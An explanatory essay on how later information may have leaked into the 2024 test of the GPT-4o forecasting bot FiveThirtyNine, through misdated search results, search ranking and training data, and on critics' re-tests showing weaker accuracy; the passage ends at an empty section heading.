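# Data leakage in the test of the forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine

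## How FiveThirtyNine was tested, and how later information could get in

FiveThirtyNine is a forecasting bot that takes a question about the future, such as whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030, and returns a probability. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation headed by Dan Hendrycks, announced it on 8 September 2024. It runs on GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's main language model, and its name plays on FiveThirtyEight, the election-forecasting site founded by Nate Silver. Phan, Zeng, Mazeika, Khoja and Hendrycks (2024) called the bot superhuman in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*.

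The claim was based on a test of 177 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines people's probabilities for future events into a crowd forecast. The bot did about as well as the crowd. But all 177 questions had already resolved when the bot answered them, so the outcomes were on the web and possibly in GPT-4o's training data. Within days, critics objected that the bot could have seen them. That would be temporal leakage, which means any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. The forecast date is the day on which the forecast is supposed to be made. Some critics inspected the bot's search results and code, and one re-tested it on 324 later questions, where it did worse than the crowd.

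AI forecasting has improved a good deal since FiveThirtyNine was tested in 2024. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems were about six months from matching top professional forecasters, and some people in the field thought that estimate too cautious. People still disagree about how much the 2024 test could show.

Silver had said in an interview that AI was 15 or 20 years from superhuman forecasting, and Phan and colleagues replied that their bot was already superhuman. They reasoned that crowds of experienced forecasters beat nearly every individual and that the bot matches such crowds. By "superhuman" they meant crowd-level accuracy, not superiority in every respect. Hendrycks was bolder in a public post, which Marginal Revolution's *AI prediction markets* (2024) reproduced. He expected AI forecasters to automate most prediction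 markets soon.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters and declared its conflict of interest, proposed a stricter definition of "superhuman" in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. Under this definition, a superhuman forecaster consistently beats the crowd on a large number of randomly selected questions, while one that only equals the crowd is human-level. The CAIS result would therefore be human-level even if nothing had leaked. If information did leak, the bot may not have equalled the crowd at all.

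### The bot

The bot follows a fixed sequence of steps. It uses a prompt to tell GPT-4o that it is an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting" and to request search queries. The program runs these queries and collects news and opinion articles. GPT-4o summarizes the key facts from the articles and from what it learned in training. It then lists reasons for and against the event and weighs each by its strength and salience. Next it combines the reasons into a tentative probability, adjusting for the tendency of news coverage to be negative and sensational. Finally, it is told to do a sanity check, adjusts the probability up or down, and prints the result. When the question was whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 presidential election, the result was 52%.

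FutureSearch describes FiveThirtyNine as two GPT-4o prompts with the most basic retrieval. Phan and colleagues gave the model no extra training (fine-tuning) for forecasting.

Facts about a question can reach the forecast only through the articles and GPT-4o's training, so a fair test on past questions has to keep later information out of both. Phan and colleagues report that the bot does poorly on very recent events, where it depends on the articles to update what GPT-4o learned in training. For example, GPT-4o finished its training while Joe Biden was still running for re-election, so it treats him as a candidate unless an article provides newer information.

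### Why test a forecaster on the past

The cleanest test of a forecaster is a prospective one, which uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are made, but it is slow. In 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament for bots from 7 January to 15 April, and some of its 297 scored questions concerned events as late as May. Tests with longer horizons take years, and the developer has usually replaced the model by the time they end.

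Researchers use retrodiction, also called backtesting, to test a forecaster on questions that have already been resolved, limiting it to information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) says the method is attractive because it gives immediate feedback, which lets a team compare versions of a system quickly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) similarly says the method is popular because waiting for results is impractical. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, the technical report behind FiveThirtyNine, credits the method to 2022 work by Zou and colleagues.

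People in finance have used backtests for much longer and have had the same problem. Paleka and colleagues recall that Enron drastically revised its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer carry the original figures. Anyone who now tests a trading rule on "1999 data" from such a database is using earnings figures that no trader had in 1999.

In the CAIS test, a leak could give answers to the bot but not to the Metaculus users, who had made their forecasts before the outcomes existed. The bot made its forecasts afterwards, under a restriction that the authors had to enforce.

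### The figures

Phan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question of whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. They restricted the bot to information available to human forecasters at the time, then scored its probability and the crowd's against the outcome, which they record as No. Over all 177 questions, they report 87.7% ± 1.4 accuracy for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd.

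The announcement of FiveThirtyNine does not define accuracy. When a reader asked about it under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, the only answer was another reader's guess that it meant the average probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The more usual definition, which Paleka and colleagues give, is the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, the question counts as 0.6 under the guessed definition and 1 under the usual one.

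Accuracy of the usual kind is a crude measure, since it rewards 51% and 99% equally. Forecasting researchers prefer the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, averaged over all questions:

(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a bot gives 30% to an event that then happens, its score on that question is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If one of its articles reveals something about the outcome and the bot gives 95% instead, its score is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, which is close to perfect but reflects the leaked information rather than forecasting skill.

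On the 177 questions, the bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before rescaling and 0.0934 after, against 0.0952 for the crowd. The rescaling method, Platt scaling, passes every probability through one fitted S-shaped curve to correct general over- or underconfidence. It moved the bot from slightly behind the crowd to slightly ahead. FutureSearch reasonably ask whether the bot would still have been ahead if the human forecasts had been rescaled the same way. Both gaps are small, at 0.0047 before rescaling and 0.0018 after. Danny Halawi and colleagues, who built an earlier forecasting system, treated a difference of 0.02 as a large margin.

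"Accuracy" is undefined, but the Brier scores suggest that it has its usual meaning, the share of questions called correctly. The crowd's 87.0% matches 154 correct calls out of 177. It fits less well as the average probability given to what actually happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, its forecasts at probability p have an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) and give the wrong outcome an average probability of 2p(1 − p), twice as much. A well-calibrated crowd with a Brier score of 0.0952 would thus have given an average of about 81% to what actually happened. If accuracy is the share of correct calls, the bot's lead is little more than one question.

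The ± 1.4 is also unexplained. With 177 questions, sampling error alone gives a share near 87% a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller figure probably measures something else, perhaps the spread between repeated runs. The technical report averages its metrics over five forecasts per question, but describes this so tersely that FutureSearch at first took the five to be human forecasts, a reading it withdrew on 12 September 2024. Whatever the margin measures, a lead of 0.7 points is well within it, so the result is fairly described as a tie.

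The scores are so close that a few leaks would be enough to change the order. If the Brier score on one question falls from 0.49 to 0.0025, as in the example above, the average over 177 questions falls by about 0.0028, which is more than the rescaled bot's lead. Two such questions would have closed the gap that existed before rescaling. A mediocre forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 would need about twenty, roughly one question in nine, to match the crowd.

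It is also unclear how the questions in the test were chosen. The technical report's condition, as quoted on LessWrong, is that the questions resolve after the end of the model's training data, but they could have opened and been discussed well before that. The report's condition also doesn't explain why there were 177 of them. The way questions are selected can itself reveal answers. In the question set that Halawi and colleagues used for their own system, Paleka and colleagues found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" among questions that had resolved by January 2024. Such a question can resolve that early only if the answer is Yes, so a forecaster that knows how the set was selected can answer it without knowing anything about Sudan. At least 3.8% of that set had this flaw. The published description of the CAIS test gives too little detail to tell whether the 177 questions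 share it.

Phan and colleagues also don't give the forecast dates. They write only that the articles came from before "a certain date". A forecast made the day before a deadline is far easier than one made six months ahead. The crowd forecast also becomes more accurate as news comes in, since Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight. According to the technical report, the crowd and the model had "access to the same amount of recent information", but an outsider can't check how closely their information matched without the dates.

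### Two safeguards and three ways past them

The announcement described two safeguards, one for the retrieved articles and one for GPT-4o's training data. The first was a date filter, a search engine's option to return only pages dated before a given day. The technical report, in the passage quoted under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, says the filter was used "so as not to leak the answer to the model". The second was GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, the date when the developer says a model's training data ends. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff, and the test questions resolved after that. Paleka and colleagues say the system also has a leakage filter, which discards retrieved articles that obviously contain information from after the forecast date, but the announcement does not mention it.

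Later information can get past a date filter and a stated cutoff by three routes.

A page dated 2022 may contain news from 2024, because publishers update articles without changing the publication date, and the sidebars, adverts and comments around an old article show current material.

Ranking leakage can occur even when every page is old and unaltered, because the search engine selects and orders the results using information from after the forecast date. The writer Gwern Branwen gave an example in the LessWrong discussion. If Israel did attack Iran, earlier articles predicting an attack would rise in the results and those arguing the opposite would fall, so a model that reads the top few would lean toward the correct forecast.

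Later information can also get in through the model's training data, without any search. Developers state a knowledge cutoff to warn users that answers about later events are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that this date may cover only the main body of training text, and that data collected later, such as users' preferences between answers, can carry some newer information into the model. The model cannot have learned anything from after the day the developer released it, but that day can be many months after the stated cutoff.

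## What critics found in the search results and the code

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, checked the date filter on an example from the announcement, the question about an Israeli attack on Iran. He searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to pages from before 1 October 2023, around the stated end of GPT-4o's training data. Google dated the first result 11 August 2022, but Habryka found updates on the page from 19 April 2024, the day of an Israeli strike on Iran. If the bot had received that page while forecasting as of an earlier date, it would have had news of the strike.

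Habryka wrote that this was the first query he had tried on any topic. His result is some evidence that such pages are common, though a rate can't be estimated from one search. If only one search in fifty returned an updated page as the top result, he would have had a 2% chance of finding one on his first try. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) have since audited Google's date filter on a large scale.

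Habryka then read the bot's source code to see whether the program would have filtered out the page he had found. To date an article, the program first checked for tags such as "datePublished" and "pubdate", which publishers include in a page's code for search engines and other software. These tags record when an article first appeared, and the publication date in the page's tag was still 11 August 2022. As far as he could tell, the program would have sent GPT-4o the full text, including the 2024 updates. He acknowledged that some other part of the program might remove the page, but he had found nothing that dealt with modified articles.

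### The authors' reply and Habryka's correction

Habryka had missed a discussion on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Users there were trading on whether the CAIS claim had substantive flaws. In the comments, a user called AdamK, probably Adam Khoja, one of the bot's authors, answered the charge of leakage by saying that articles had been screened more rigorously than the critics assumed. Hendrycks also answered critics there and stood by the word "superhuman".

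After reading AdamK's comment, Habryka went back to the code and added a correction at the top of his post, saying that the program did check for tags that record when a page was last updated. He guessed that these tags were unreliable, but he credited the authors for trying. He still doubted that the code dealt with every kind of leak, and he offered to bet that the bot would do worse than advertised in a prospective test.

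His finding about Google still holds after the correction, since the date filter did return a page with news from 2024. But it no longer follows that the page would have reached the bot. He quoted only the publication tag, so it is unclear whether the page also had an update tag. The program could have recognised the page as too new if it had an accurate update tag, but the page could have passed if that tag was missing or the publisher's software had not changed it.

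FutureSearch also read the code and were less impressed by the check. To them, the program's estimate of when an article was last modified seemed to depend on Google's index, which they call faulty, and on a short script that looks for dates with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Such a script finds only dates in formats its author anticipated. An update tag also does not cover the sidebars and adverts around an article.

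None of this was in the technical report, which mentions only the search engine's date cutoff. Habryka's first reading was therefore a fair interpretation of what CAIS had published, though it was wrong about the code.

### Did Israel attack Iran?

Phan and colleagues wrote that the Israeli attack "did not occur", but Habryka's page had updates from the day of an Israeli strike. Crisis Group, an organisation that studies armed conflicts, reports that unnamed Israeli officials confirmed a strike on an Iranian military air base in response to Iran's 13 April attack on Israel. Iranian authorities said air defences had shot down "suspicious objects" over Isfahan without casualties or damage. In the BBC's live coverage, two US officials said an Israeli missile had hit Iran, while Iranian state media played down the reports.

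The discrepancy seems to arise because CAIS's announcement left out the word "deadly". The matching question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Israel carry out a deadly attack within Iran before May 1, 2024?*, had 188 forecasters and a crowd forecast of 1%. It resolved No, which fits a strike that killed nobody. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked whether the Israeli military would carry out any strike on Iranian territory before 1 October 2024. That question did not require deaths, and it resolved Yes with a closing date of 18 April, when it was already 19 April in Iran. If CAIS used the Metaculus question, it recorded the outcome correctly but paraphrased the question too loosely in its announcement.

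The leaked news could therefore have helped the bot or hurt it. According to the updated page, Israel had struck, nobody had died, and both governments seemed content to leave it there. Those details would justify a lower probability of a deadly attack in the remaining days of April. But if the bot's forecast reflected only the news that Israel had attacked Iran, and it answered 90%, its Brier score on that question would be 0.81, which adds about 0.0046 to an average over 177 questions. That is nearly the whole difference between the bot and the crowd before rescaling, and in this case the leak would have widened the gap.

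Whether the updates of 19 April were a leak also depends on the forecast date, which CAIS did not publish. A second Metaculus question, NMorrison's *Israel Deadly Attack on Iran Before May 2024* (2024), asks whether a US war with Iran would follow such an attack. It opened on 13 April 2024, so the question it builds on was probably open by then. The updates were a leak if CAIS had the bot forecast as of 15 April, but if it chose 25 April, they were ordinary news that the human forecasters also had. Habryka's cutoff of October 2023 was probably much earlier than the test's, but a page that Google dates to 2022 would pass either cutoff.

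### Why date filters fail

Updated pages are one source of leakage. Another, according to Paleka and colleagues, is that a search engine often has no reliable record of when a page first appeared. They searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but prominently mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. A bot asked to forecast the winner as of September would have found the answer on that page.

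Gwern Branwen said in the LessWrong discussion that Google's search by date had been broken for some time, and suggested searching for "Xi Jinping" with a date range such as 2013 to see the problem. He guessed that the results are so bad because Google has dropped many old pages from its index, which leaves misdated new pages as a larger share of the rest. Suppose the index has 1,000 pages that really date from 2013 and 50 newer ones with a false 2013 date. About 5% of the pages that pass the filter are then misdated. If Google drops 900 of the old pages, that share rises to a third. Branwen's theory would explain why the filter gets worse for earlier dates.

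Other researchers also relied on this feature. FutureSearch point to *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, a 2024 paper by Hsieh and colleagues, which compared Manifold forecasts from 15 April 2024 with a language model's forecasts from a later, unstated date and used Google's date range to keep out newer information.

### Leakage through ranking

Branwen's main argument was about ranking leakage, which would remain even if a researcher could search an archive of the web exactly as it stood on the forecast date.

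After an event, journalists and bloggers link to articles that predicted it, and readers look those articles up. These links and visits help the articles rise in search results. Articles that predicted the opposite get fewer of both, and Branwen expected many of them to disappear from the web or stop being discussed. If eight old articles predicted an attack and twelve doubted it, a representative selection of five would contain two that predicted it and three that doubted it. A ranking influenced by the attack might return four that predicted it and one that doubted it, all genuine and correctly dated.

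The effect is probably weaker for events that never happened, since few people later link to articles about an attack that did not occur. But a bot that finds only a few obscure warnings could still learn something from that.

Paleka and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, took up Branwen's hypothesis and looked for signs of it. They point out that a search restricted to 2022 does not use the search engine of 2022. It uses today's ranking software, trained on later data, to sort the old pages. They then searched for terms that became famous only after the cutoff:

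| Search | Restricted to | Prominent in the results | What made it famous later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jan 6" | before 2020 | an article on how the Electoral College works | the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 |
| "wuhan" | before December 2018 | the Wuhan Institute of Virology | the debate over the origin of COVID-19 |
| "October 7" | before 2022 | articles on conflict in the Middle East | the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023 |
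| "Yamal" | first half of 2022 | a Barcelona fan forum on the 14-year-old Lamine Yamal | his later career in football |
| "TV show fantasy" | before 2011 | a discussion of the book *Game of Thrones* | the television series of 2011 |

The "jan 6" search results contained both kinds of leak. The first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was the old article on the Electoral College, which Paleka and colleagues think the search engine returned only because of what happened in 2021.

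For comparison, they also searched for "June 18" with the same date restriction they had used for "October 7". This gave ordinary results about the date and no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on 18 June 1815. The results for "October 7" mentioned two separate military engagements. So the search engine doesn't seem to link every date to a war.

Some of the examples are weaker than others. Congress has long counted the electoral votes on 6 January after a presidential election, so an article about the Electoral College was a reasonable result for "jan 6" even before 2021, though perhaps not near the top. HBO had ordered *Game of Thrones* in 2010, which may explain some of the book's prominence before 2011. The Yamal result is harder to explain without leakage. In early 2022 few people outside Barcelona's fan forums had heard of the young footballer, and the name mainly referred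 to a gas-rich peninsula in Russia.

Paleka and colleagues say leakage is clear-cut when a page contains information from after the cutoff, but that they can only strongly hypothesise that later events shaped a search ranking. Proving it would require comparing today's results with those the same search gave in 2019, and outsiders have no copy of Google from that time. The researchers also chose their search terms with hindsight, and a bot working on a question from 2019 would have had little reason to look up "jan 6". However, forecasting questions do lead a bot to search for the event it is trying to predict, as in "Israel attack on Iran", and Branwen's argument predicts the largest effect for such searches.

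Checking update tags doesn't help here, because nobody has updated the pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking the pages with older language software or using a simple method such as TF-IDF. TF-IDF scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query, giving less weight to words that are common everywhere. It ignores links and visits. But it may find much worse articles, which would make the bot's forecasts worse, so the test could understate what the bot can do with a modern search engine.

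### The leakage filter and its flaws

Paleka and colleagues say that the system has a leakage filter. This may be the check on update tags that Habryka found, or a separate step that reads the articles themselves. Either way, CAIS did more than trust Google's dates, and the filter would have removed some of the pages that got past the search engine.

Paleka and colleagues have two objections to such a filter. The simpler one is that it catches obvious leaks but misses subtle ones, such as a changed job title or a sentence put into the past tense.

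Their other objection is that even a working filter can make the bot look more accurate than it is. When the filter discards an updated page, the bot doesn't see the earlier version either. That version may have pointed toward the wrong outcome, and people forecasting at the time would have read it and perhaps believed it.

Suppose a bot has to forecast, as of 1 March, whether two governments will sign a trade deal by June. Of the ten articles available, six are optimistic about the talks and four are pessimistic. The talks collapse in May, and publishers add a note about the collapse to three of the optimistic articles. The filter removes those three, leaving three optimistic articles and four pessimistic ones. If the bot used the share of optimistic articles as its probability of a deal, its forecast would fall from 60% to 43%, and its Brier score would fall from 0.36 to 0.18. The bot never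 reads about the collapse, but the collapse still affects its forecast by determining which articles the filter removes.

The filter would inflate the bot's score only if publishers update mistaken articles more often than correct ones. That is plausible for corrections, since accurate articles need none. But publishers may also add the latest news to an article that predicted the event, and the filter would then remove evidence for the right answer. Paleka and colleagues say that the filter could lead to an overestimate of the bot's ability, but they do not measure how large it would be. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a filtered test, but it doesn't show that the bot's score was too high.

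### From an open route to an affected forecast

A leaked page can change the result only if the bot retrieves it, the checks let it through and GPT-4o uses it. Habryka showed that the search engine returned such pages. But he typed the query himself, whereas GPT-4o writes the bot's queries, and he did not run the bot on the question.

GPT-4o did not always make full use of an answer contained in the articles it was given. In September 2024, some weeks after the Democratic Party had nominated Kamala Harris for president, a user of the public demo asked whether she would be the nominee. The bot retrieved articles from after the convention that made the nomination clear, along with older ones from when it was still uncertain, and gave a probability of 75%. On a resolved question, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.0625, while a forecaster who believed the newer articles would score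 close to a perfect 0.

The same user also gave the bot's prompt to ChatGPT without any articles. ChatGPT gave a 20% probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, compared with 18% from the full bot, and a 70% probability of a Chinese moon landing before 2050, compared with 85%. The articles made little difference on the first question and a moderate difference on the second, but none of them could have reported the outcome. A page that reports the outcome is much stronger evidence than anything a forecaster can normally find, so these trials are little help in estimating how much a leak would change the bot's forecasts.

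The inspection of search results and code proves that leaks were possible, but it doesn't show how many forecasts were affected. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing the flaws in their own examples would lower the published scores, but they argue that the scores are hard to trust because forecasters could have benefited from the flaws. That is enough to put the burden of proof on CAIS, because a handful of leaks could have produced the tie it reported. Counting the leaks would require the text of the articles that the bot received for each of the 177 questions. Habryka and FutureSearch worked instead from the code and from Google's general behaviour, and repeating the searches now would not recover those articles, because the pages and their ranking have changed.

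## What the model already knew, and how the bot did on later questions

GPT-4o may also have learned the outcome of a question in training, which would have given the bot the answer without any search. To prevent this, Phan and colleagues relied on the model's stated training cutoff of October 2023.

That date is advice to users, and it may not cover data collected after the main training text. Developers usually have people compare pairs of answers and train the model on their choices. If someone comparing answers in early 2024 chose the one that correctly named the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, the model could learn the name from that choice. Only a little news gets in this way, but one fact can be enough to answer a forecasting question.

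Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Even the release date is not a safe limit if the developer adds news to the model's standing instructions. Anthropic reportedly told its Claude chatbot, whose cutoff was November 2024, that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. CAIS wrote its own prompt, so this probably did not affect its test. But using only questions that resolved after GPT-4o's release would have left far fewer of them, because OpenAI released the model in May 2024, less than four months before CAIS announced the bot. A gap of three months would have been a reasonable compromise, leaving questions from February to August 2024.

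### Signs of later knowledge in GPT-4o

Danny Halawi, whose earlier forecasting system the CAIS report cites, posted his objections on X in September 2024. In the summary quoted under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, he says GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker, which happened on 25 October 2023. He adds that the Metaculus dataset included a question about this.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI if "October 2023" means that the training data ran to the end of the month, because GPT-4o would then be expected to know about Johnson. Either way, the test has a problem if CAIS treated a question that resolved on 25 October as falling after the cutoff. Halawi presumably used "the Metaculus dataset" to mean the 177 questions, though he could have meant a larger collection from which CAIS drew them.

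Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found that the model, when questioned, seemed to be aware of an earthquake in November. November is past the cutoff on any reading, so this is potentially stronger evidence than the Johnson example. But Alexander doesn't say which earthquake it was or what the model got right. Damaging earthquakes happen somewhere in most months, so merely agreeing that there had been one would be very weak evidence, while the right place and death toll would be much harder to guess.

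Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, saying that the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2023. This time it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. The meeting had not been announced until 8 November.

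The researchers concede that the model could have guessed the date. Reuters had reported in early October that the White House was planning a meeting, and the summit was due in mid-November. The model's answer also describes the meeting as planned before stating that it took place, as one might expect from a model that had read only the advance reports. It would have helped to ask about another meeting planned for that month that fell through. If the model had said that one took place too, it would probably have been guessing.

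The experiment does show that a model's denials are poor evidence of what it knows, because adding one sentence got the model to give a date instead of a denial. Telling a model to ignore what it knows isn't reliable either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers ask models to pretend they don't know something. Researchers therefore need questions whose outcomes the model has never seen.

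### How many of the 177 questions were at risk

The Johnson and earthquake examples suggest that the doubtful period was roughly the second half of October and November 2023. CAIS's announcement doesn't list the questions or give their resolution dates, so the number from those weeks is unknown. The blogger titotal complained in *Is superhuman AI forecasting BS* that readers had to search the comments on Manifold for even a little information about how the questions were selected. The only criterion titotal discusses is a minimum of 20 forecasters per question, which is unrelated to dates.

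If the questions resolved at an even rate from mid-October 2023 to the end of August 2024, about 25 of the 177 would fall in the doubtful weeks. The real number could be very different, and GPT-4o's training data probably included only some of the outcomes. Most of those would have made little difference, because the bot would have forecast many of the questions well without them.

### The re-test on later questions

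Halawi also reran the bot on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023, using the authors' code, including their models, prompts and search. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the later questions, the bot improved on that score by only about half as much as the crowd did. On the original 177 questions, its improvement was 97% of the crowd's, even before rescaling.

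Halawi's condition is stricter than the one CAIS used. A question that resolved in December 2023 might have opened in the summer, when GPT-4o's training data was still being collected. If a question opened after November, the model can't have learned its outcome from data collected up to then, except in the rare case that the event had already happened. His condition reduces leakage through training but doesn't rule it out, because news could have entered the model in 2024, before its release.

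Halawi had built a competing system, but his result for FiveThirtyNine is consistent with what he had found for his own system. According to FutureSearch, that system scored 0.179 against 0.149 for the crowd, and it was considerably more elaborate than FiveThirtyNine. It would be surprising if FiveThirtyNine, with two prompts and a basic search, did better.

### Why the bot might have done worse

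Search leaks don't explain why FiveThirtyNine did so much better in the first test than in the second. Halawi used the same search code, and the web still contained the outcomes of his questions, so updated pages and leaky rankings should have helped the bot in both tests. If they had been enough to produce the original tie with the crowd, they should have brought the bot close to the crowd again. Either the leaks helped a little in both tests, or they helped a lot in both and the bot's real ability is worse than its score of 0.195 suggests.

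Leakage through training could explain part of the difference, since Halawi's questions fall outside the doubtful weeks. Human forecasts in the training data could also have contributed. Paleka and colleagues point out that people often discuss a question for months or years before it resolves, so a model's training data may include their probabilities, which the model can copy. For a question that opened before October 2023, GPT-4o's training data might include the Metaculus forecast itself. This would not be temporal leakage, because the forecast was public at the time, but it would help the bot match the crowd on older questions and not on Halawi's.

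The crowd did worse on the second set of questions, scoring 0.141 compared with 0.0952 on the first. It could not have seen the outcomes in either case, so Halawi's questions must have been harder, or he must have taken the forecasts earlier, when less was known. Paleka and colleagues explain why Brier scores from different sets can't be compared directly. A forecaster who knows only how often a kind of event happens, and always gives that probability, has an expected score of 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, but is no more skilful in the second case.

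Forecasters' scores also differ less on easy questions. If nearly everyone can see that an event won't happen, a good forecaster might give it 2% and a mediocre one 8%, and their scores would differ by only 0.006. In the re-test the bot's score was 1.38 times the crowd's, a gap of 0.054. If that ratio had held on the original questions, the gap would have been 0.037 and the bot would have scored about 0.132, compared with the reported 0.0999. There is no strong reason to expect the ratio to stay constant, but the calculation suggests that difficulty explains some of the change and leaves much of it unexplained.

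Rescaling, the correction for over- and underconfidence that CAIS had used, matters less. It is unclear from the summary of the re-test whether Halawi applied it. In the original test, it lowered the bot's score by 0.0065. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that when Metaculus applied the same method to other bots, their scores on yes-or-no questions improved by an average of 0.016. Subtracting 0.016 from Halawi's figure gives 0.179, which is still far worse than the crowd's score.

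Chance matters more for the smaller test. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a noticeably worse forecaster would still win 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. If the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, that figure falls to about 9% with 177 questions and 4% with 324. If the difference between the bot's and the crowd's scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average difference has a standard error of 0.015 over 177 questions and 0.011 over 324. Halawi's gap would then be nearly five times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation for it. But the original test could easily have missed a real gap of 0.03.

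An easier set of questions, some knowledge from training and luck could together have produced the original result without any search leakage. Complete knowledge of 25 outcomes would lower the bot's score from the estimated 0.132 to about 0.113, and the reported 0.0999 is about one standard error below that. Many other combinations also fit, including some in which GPT-4o knew none of the outcomes. The re-test is good evidence that the bot was less accurate than the crowd, but it can't show what made the first test look better.

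*AI forecasting in 2026* lists the failed replication among the problems with testing models that may already have seen the outcomes. Leakage may be why the replication failed, but the two scores alone are not enough to establish that.

### Calls for a second check

One reader on LessWrong thought the re-test result was so bad that someone else should check Halawi's method or repeat the experiment before anyone trusted it. Another replied that 0.195 was not so bad, since Manifold advertises a score of 0.17. A third rightly objected that scores mean little unless the forecasters answer the same questions, but considered the gap between the bot and the crowd conclusive if Halawi had run the test correctly.

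The request was reasonable, because the quoted summary gives the scores and the number of questions but not the forecast dates, and a mistake in the dates could be serious. If Halawi had given the bot articles from the day a question opened and compared its forecast with the crowd's from a month later, the crowd would have had an unfair advantage. Nothing suggests that he did this, and even FutureSearch called his earlier work by far the best of the four papers it reviewed. But nearly two years later, *AI forecasting in 2026* still described his finding as informal.

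Another reader asked the authors for a follow-up on the controversy. None of the replies that titotal describes, from about a week after the announcement, addresses the re-test. The Metaculus team invited Hendrycks to enter the bot in its tournament for AI forecasters and offered to pay for the use of the model.

### The live bot with and without news

titotal, a computational physicist by profession, was the user who gave the bot's prompt to ChatGPT without any articles, to find out what the articles contributed. titotal also replaced the prompt with a simple request for a detailed analysis and then with a request for a number alone.

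| Set-up | China invades Taiwan by 2030 | China lands on the Moon before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, with articles | 18% | 85% |
| Its prompt, without articles | 20% | 70% |
| Simple request for an analysis | 35% | 85% |
| Request for a number alone | 30% | 80% |

On the Moon question, the simple request used no articles and gave the same 85% as the full bot. titotal pointed to other research that had found plain GPT-4 to be a poor forecaster, in one study no better than guessing 50%. titotal argued that if FiveThirtyNine gives much the same answers as the plain model on questions about the real future, it is probably not much better. Its high score on past questions would then have to come from a flaw in the test, such as Google's ranking of old articles revealing what happened later.

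The argument has some force, because the comparison uses questions whose outcomes could not have leaked. But two questions can't support much of a conclusion, since two forecasters can give similar probabilities on a couple of questions and still differ considerably in accuracy over hundreds. When titotal asked the bot five times whether Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2090, the answers ranged from 30% to 60%, so a difference of 15 points may be noise. Articles also help least when an event is years or decades away. The 177 test questions had resolved within about a year of the cutoff, so a recent news report could matter a great deal for them.

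Even if the articles add little, this would not show that the leak came from search. Plain GPT-4o has the same training as the bot, so any outcomes it had learned would raise its score on past questions without the articles. Halawi's result also counts against titotal's suggestion about ranking, since the bot used the same search engine in the re-test and still did poorly.

titotal's small test on open questions is more informative about the bot's accuracy. On 16 September 2024 titotal compared its forecasts with those on Manifold and Metaculus, mostly for questions that were about to close. All of these have since resolved:

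| Question | Crowd | Bot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter reaches the age of 100 | 95% | 35% | Yes |
| US central bank cuts rates by more than 0.25 points in September | 52% | 15% | Yes |
| Joe Biden is impeached in his first term | 1.4% | 7% | No |
| Manchester City lead the Premier League on 1 October | 82% | 85% | No |
| JD Vance and Tim Walz shake hands at their debate | 83% | 65% | Yes |
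| The dollar reaches 0.935 euros before October | 1% | 65% | No |
| Armed conflict between China and the US or its partners kills troops before October | 1% | 30% | No |
| California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becomes law before October | 50% | 75% | No |
| Russia bans YouTube completely before October | 2% | 60% | No |

The bot's Brier score on these nine questions works out at 0.38, compared with 0.13 for the crowds and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The sample is tiny, and it consists mostly of questions about events that would resolve very soon, which Phan and colleagues had warned that the bot forecasts poorly. On several of them, the bot failed to allow for how little time was left. For example, with two weeks to go and the dollar at 0.90 euros, it gave a 65% chance of a rise to 0.935.

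## How much date-filtered search leaks, and what leak-free tests show

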